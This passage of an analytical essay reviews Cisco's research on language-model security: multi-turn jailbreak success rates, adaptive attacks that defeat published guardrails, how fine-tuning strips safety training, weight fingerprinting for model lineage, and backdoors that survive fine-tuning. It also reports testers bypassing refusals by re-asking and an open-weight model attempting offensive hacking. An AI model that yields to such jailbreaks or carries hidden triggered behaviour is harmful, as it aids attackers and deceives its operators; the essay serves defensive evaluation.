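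Conley and Chang warn against judging a model by one number, but the leaderboard's headline score is one number. Its formula gives GPT-5.4 a score of 86.3 when applied to their May figures, which counts as excellent even though about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on the model succeeded. Buyers should also look at the separate rates, which are shown when they open a model's entry.

### The case for and against outside guardrails

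Chang mainly recommends adding guardrails outside the model. To stop a multi-turn attack, these guardrails have to check the whole conversation, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) also argues, because the attacker's intent may not appear in any one message. The same problem arises with AI agents, which can do damage through a series of actions that each look harmless. In October 2026, Cisco released Project Quarry, an open-source language for writing rules that detect such sequences, as Townsend (2026) reported in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*.

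She also recommends testing repeatedly, with attacks that adapt. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) describes a version of this that Cisco sells. A customer states in plain language what the system must not do, and the software plans attacks, tries them and adapts them to the replies. Cisco is adding Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, to devise better attacks. Customers may use it only on systems they have permission to test.

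The third proposal is that developers publish single-turn and multi-turn rates together, with the multi-turn rate broken down by strategy. In *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by 'multi-turn' prompt attacks* (2025), Chang told IT Brew that exposing weaknesses openly helps developers improve later versions. Publishing both rates would be useful and take little work. Conley and Chang's related rule, to send any model for manual review if its two rates differ by more than 15 points, works less well. It flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, but would pass a model that failed 80 percent of the time on both tests.

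The main objection to outside guardrails comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper that the 2025 study cites. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence and put substantial resources into refining those attacks, they got past most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time.

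Chang and colleagues presented this as a contrast between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and as support for using several layers of defence. But Nasr and colleagues compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, whether or not the attacker holds a conversation. Their result casts doubt on filters sold on the basis of tests with a fixed set of attacks. Neither Cisco study tested any added guardrail, including the company's own, so the studies provide no evidence that a guardrail would do better.

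Chang accepts part of the objection. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, she says guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". If a filter stopped nine in ten of the attacks that worked on Mistral Large-2, the success rate would fall from 93 to about 9 percent. An attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have a 62 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The filter would be much more useful if the operator also noticed the failed attempts and closed the account.

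Making attacks expensive is more realistic than stopping them all, and there is good evidence that developers can do it. In July 2026, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a separate ranking from Cisco's. It tested four closed models with their safeguards in place and estimated the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a jailbreak that worked in every field tested. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

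FAR.AI credited the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, including filters, monitoring and safety training. It did not measure each layer separately, so the results support the layered approach more than they support buying a filter from a third party. Even if a company puts an open-weight model behind such layers, attackers can download the same model and, before trying the company's version, practise where no operator sees their failed attempts.

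## Fine-tuning, model lineage and country of origin

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it and publish the result under a new name. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and a company choosing among them sees a name and a publisher. A model with "Llama" in its name may not be as safe as Meta's original, and a model from an American publisher may be derived from a Chinese one.

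### What fine-tuning did to Llama 2

In 2024, Robust Intelligence tested whether fine-tuning on harmless material weakens a model's safety training. Cisco's account of the work is credited to Blaine Nelson, not Chang. The team compared Llama-2-7B, a Meta model that had resisted jailbreaks well in the team's earlier research, with three versions that Microsoft researchers had trained further on medical, financial and legal text. It gave each model 250 jailbreak prompts and scored every reply from 0 to 4 for harmfulness, counting scores above 1 as harmful.

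The original model gave harmful replies 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 26.4, 26.8 and 27.6 percent for the three fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned versions understood the prompts slightly less well, so better comprehension does not explain the increase.

Nelson wrote in one place that the fine-tuned models were "over 22 times more likely" to give a harmful response, and in another that the *odds* were over 22 times greater. Only the statement about odds is right. Odds divide the harmful replies by the harmless ones, whereas a rate divides them by all replies. For the version with 66 harmful replies out of 250, against 4 for the original, the two ratios are

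$$\frac{66/184}{4/246}\approx 22.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{66/250}{4/250}=16.5$$

The ratio of rates averages about 17 across the three versions. Even that average is shaky, because it depends on just four harmful replies from the original model, and four more would have halved it. The increase of about 25 percentage points is more reliable.

Nelson's tentative explanation is that safety training only makes harmful text less probable, so the model can still produce it. The library's chatbot, for example, can still name the murderer. If the library fine-tunes it on thousands of book reviews, the training changes its parameters to suit the reviews, and nothing in the process keeps the probability of naming the murderer low.

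Microsoft's researchers made all three versions by the same method, so they are closer to one experiment than to three. That method used a large amount of specialist text, and lighter fine-tuning may do less damage. Training on reasoning data did similar damage in the 2025 work by Zhou and colleagues and in *Self-Jailbreaking*, although including safety examples can limit it. A company therefore needs to test the version it will run, after its own fine-tuning.

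In Cisco's November 2025 post on the eight open-weight models, Chang and Conley asked developers to take measures to prevent users from "fine-tuning the security away". Developers could do a fair amount to limit accidental damage, for instance by publishing safety examples for customers to mix into their training data. Deliberate removal is much harder to prevent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the original training data so that fine-tuning has less to uncover, but this may also make the model less useful for legitimate work.

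### Tracing a model's ancestry

Publishers do not always say which model they started from, and they can easily make a false claim to have trained one from scratch. In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, free software that checks whether two models share an origin (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026). Chang wrote the release announcement with Ehsan Aghaei, Ankit Garg and Sanket Mendapara.

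The same four people wrote Cisco's definition of model provenance, the chain of derivation from earlier models' trained weights to a model's own. The definition includes copying, fine-tuning, merging, compression and distillation. It excludes a shared design, shared training data and a shared family name. By this standard, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are unrelated because neither model's weights came from the other's. A model that Nvidia fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen is related to Qwen, regardless of its name.

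The kit first compares the models' designs, which takes milliseconds. If that is inconclusive, it examines the weights. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the pattern of distances between embeddings is particular to one training run. The kit compares those patterns and the sizes of the embeddings. It also compares the small layers that keep numbers in a workable range, which fine-tuning barely changes, and how the strength of the weights varies from the first layer to the last. Finally, it compares a sample of the weights directly. These should be almost uncorrelated in two models trained separately, even if their designs are identical. The kit combines the five comparisons into a score between 0 and 1, and treats 0.70 as the threshold for a shared origin.

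Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 of them related, and it misjudged four. All four involved drastic changes, such as cutting a model from 12 layers to four or replacing its vocabulary. The kit therefore works well on ordinary fine-tuned copies, but someone who wanted to hide a model's ancestry could start with changes like these.

### Nemotron and Qwen

Chang, Shah and colleagues used the kit's weight comparison in their August 2026 study, *Models don't have passports*. They coined the term "provenance entanglement" for technical lineage that crosses company and national borders. Nvidia's Nemotron family made a good test because Nvidia states which models it built on Qwen weights, which on Meta's Llama weights and which on its own.

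For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue of 184 and counted how many were Qwen models. They did the same with the 100 most similar models in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. VAIL's method compares how models respond to a fixed input, without using their weights. If ancestry did not affect similarity, Qwen's share of these neighbours should roughly match its share of the catalogue, which was 12.0 percent for Cisco and 14.9 percent for VAIL. The table shows the actual shares, with the ratio to the catalogue share in brackets.

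| Models compared with Qwen | Qwen share, Cisco | Qwen share, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron built on Qwen weights | 20.9% (1.74) | 28.1% (1.89) |
| Nemotron built on Nvidia's own weights | 11.9% (0.99) | 20.4% (1.37) |
| Nemotron built on Llama weights | 0.0% (0.00) | 3.9% (0.26) |
| All Nemotron | 15.3% (1.27) | 21.7% (1.46) |
| Google's models | 9.7% (0.81) | 14.9% (1.00) |
| Meta's models | 3.6% (0.30) | 2.2% (0.15) |

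Google's and Meta's models served as controls because neither company has disclosed using Qwen weights. Qwen was not over-represented among those models' neighbours. The order of the three Nemotron groups is also convincing. When Chang, Shah and colleagues shuffled the models among the groups at random 100,000 times, an ordering at least as strong never appeared with Cisco's data and appeared once with VAIL's.

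The result for all Nemotron models is weaker, with a 95 percent interval in Cisco's catalogue of 0.99 to 1.56, which includes 1, the value expected if there were no connection. This isn't much of a problem for the study, because the pooled figure combines 22 models built on Qwen with 15 that were not. A bigger problem is that many of the Nemotron models are closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. The researchers acknowledge that the intervals may be too narrow.

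These averages would not help a buyer check a single model. In Cisco's catalogue, the Qwen share ranged from 7 to 33 percent both for models built on Qwen weights and for those built on Nvidia's own. In VAIL's catalogue, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen neighbours. The buyer would do better to use the kit to compare the model directly with a suspected parent. VAIL's raised figure for models built on Nvidia's own weights may come from Nvidia's use of Qwen to generate training data, but the researchers could not separate that from other explanations.

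The study also recovered a lineage that Nvidia had already published, and the researchers needed Nvidia's disclosures to know whether their methods worked. The headline of SecurityWeek's article, *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, could suggest that Cisco had exposed a secret. The researchers showed that a model's ancestry leaves a measurable trace, which is useful for checking a publisher's claims. They did not measure how risky that ancestry is or test any model for vulnerabilities, bias or backdoors.

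### Three ways to use a Chinese model

Chang argues from this work that a publisher's country is an incomplete measure of a model's risk. In Cisco's post on the study, she says that the right evidence depends on a rule's purpose. The risk that a foreign government will obtain data or cut off a service depends on who hosts the model, receives the data and controls updates, while assessing the risk of an inherited fault requires evidence about the model's weights, training and behaviour.

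A model from an American publisher can be built on Chinese models. Nvidia trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen, which is also Chinese. A Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), lists Nemotron among American open-weight models. A company that banned only models from Chinese publishers would still allow AceReason-Nemotron-7B.

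Being based on Alibaba's Qwen does not in itself make a model dangerous. Chang, Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, survived later fine-tuning or passed from one model to another through distillation. The researchers in those experiments planted the backdoors deliberately, so the results show that a model can inherit a fault, not that Qwen has one. But if faults can survive a change of publisher, a government that distrusts Alibaba has reason to distrust Nvidia's Qwen-based models too. Chang's finding therefore supports a wider ban about as well as it supports a narrower one.

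The label can also exaggerate the danger. When a company runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers, Alibaba cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent, told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, which also keeps data away from the developer. But anything in the weights remains, including any weakness to jailbreaks like the one tests found in DeepSeek's models. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run the models themselves. The risk is greater if the model works as an agent with access to files and the internet, because a backdoored agent could send data out without its developer's help.

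When a company uses a service hosted by a Chinese vendor, however, country matters a great deal. The company's prompts go to a business subject to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. The model's lineage doesn't change this risk, because an American model on the same servers would expose the same data. Chang's framework gives the right result in this case, but so does the simple country label.

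### Has Chang changed position on China?

Chang's early writing on China supports caution about hosted services. *Warring State* traced the theft of foreign companies' secrets to the Chinese Communist Party's need for economic growth, which is a good reason not to send secrets to a Chinese server. It did not discuss downloaded models, which their makers can no longer access, and her 2026 argument does not contradict it.

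By 2025 Chang was judging developers by what they did about safety. In their November post, she and Conley wrote that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, a French company, "did not acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports". They credited Zhipu, another Chinese developer, with running safety tests. The DeepSeek model they had attacked in their own tests was v3.1. If their criticism covers the whole company, it is too broad, because the R1 report included safety tests. The *State of AI Security* report that Chang helped to lead in 2026 also criticized repositories for offering no proof of a model's country of origin, so she evidently thinks the country is worth knowing.

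Chang's wording on country of origin has varied more than her position. The August study calls a publisher's country an "incomplete" proxy, but in Techstrong TV's *AI Model Provenance and the Limits of Country of Origin* she called country of origin "a poor proxy for risk", while describing it as one piece of the puzzle. "Incomplete" is well supported, but justifying "poor" would require measuring the risk of many models and showing that country predicts little of it, which the study did not attempt. As a rough check, multi-turn attacks in her 2025 results succeeded on average 71 percent of the time against the three Chinese models and 52 percent against the four American ones, yet the two worst models were French and American. Country seems somewhat informative in those results, but eight models are far too few to say how much.

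### The case for judging by country

In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China took the opposite view. One finding was that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is the hardest point for Chang to answer, because much of what she recommends is testing. A backdoor might activate only when a prompt contains a certain project name, and a tester who doesn't know the name would see a normal model. Cisco's fingerprints would not reveal the backdoor either. When tests cannot rule out a fault, a buyer has to rely on trust in the developer, and it is reasonable to trust a developer less if a rival government can compel it to act in secret.

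Censorship is another fault that can remain in a downloaded model. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If a developer complies through training, and not just with a filter on its own website, the model's weights carry the censorship to anyone who downloads them. An American company that used such a model to summarise news about Taiwan could get slanted summaries even if it sent no data to China. Ordinary tests can find this more easily than a backdoor, provided they include questions on censored topics.

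The committee chairmen also compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it took years and billions of dollars. The comparison holds for habits and software built around a model, but it is weaker for the model itself, since a company can keep running its copy even if the developer stops publishing new models.

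Procurement officers also need a rule they can apply. They can check a developer's name in a minute, whereas checking a model's lineage takes disclosures, software and judgement. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the act bars the Pentagon and contractors working for it from using AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the firm behind it. For other Chinese developers, the ban depends on whether the Secretary of Defense issues guidance. The Pentagon also put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, which bans it from direct defence contracts. Alibaba denies military ties, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). A ban on contracts does not obviously cover a free download of Alibaba's Qwen, or an Nvidia model built on it.

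Congress has begun to address that gap. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes a Senate proposal that would cover more Chinese developers, as well as "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from restricted models through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. In mid-October the proposal was still part of an unfinished defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Trump administration has also considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and would then have to decide whether Qwen-based Nemotron models count as Chinese.

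A sensible rule for defence would probably combine the two approaches by banning named developers, requiring vendors to declare which models theirs came from, and spot-checking the declarations with fingerprints. Chang and her co-authors take no position on which restrictions governments should adopt. Cisco has a stake in that decision because it sells a supply-chain product that checks provenance and, according to its *AI Supply Chain Risk Management*, addresses "geopolitical risks".

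### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

A procurement ban also doesn't stop attackers from downloading whichever model suits them. How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are at hacking. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model nearly seven months older.

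Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went further that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 of the same attack on average and completed it in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no defenders and a deliberate way in, so the result applies more to small, badly protected networks than to a bank's.

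The gap may have stopped shrinking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later estimate from the research group Epoch AI, Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, though by a different measure. The closed models also keep improving. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built. If the lag stays near six months, people will be able to download models with similar skill during 2027. However, AISI warns that past gaps do not show whether open-weight models will match the latest advances.

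Weak refusals do little harm in a model that cannot hack. They matter more as open-weight models catch up with monitored services, because defenders have less time to prepare before anyone can run a model with the same abilities unmonitored. The refusals AISI encountered were weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Better refusals would deter casual misuse, but a capable attacker could fine-tune them away and then use the model against companies that have never run a Chinese model.
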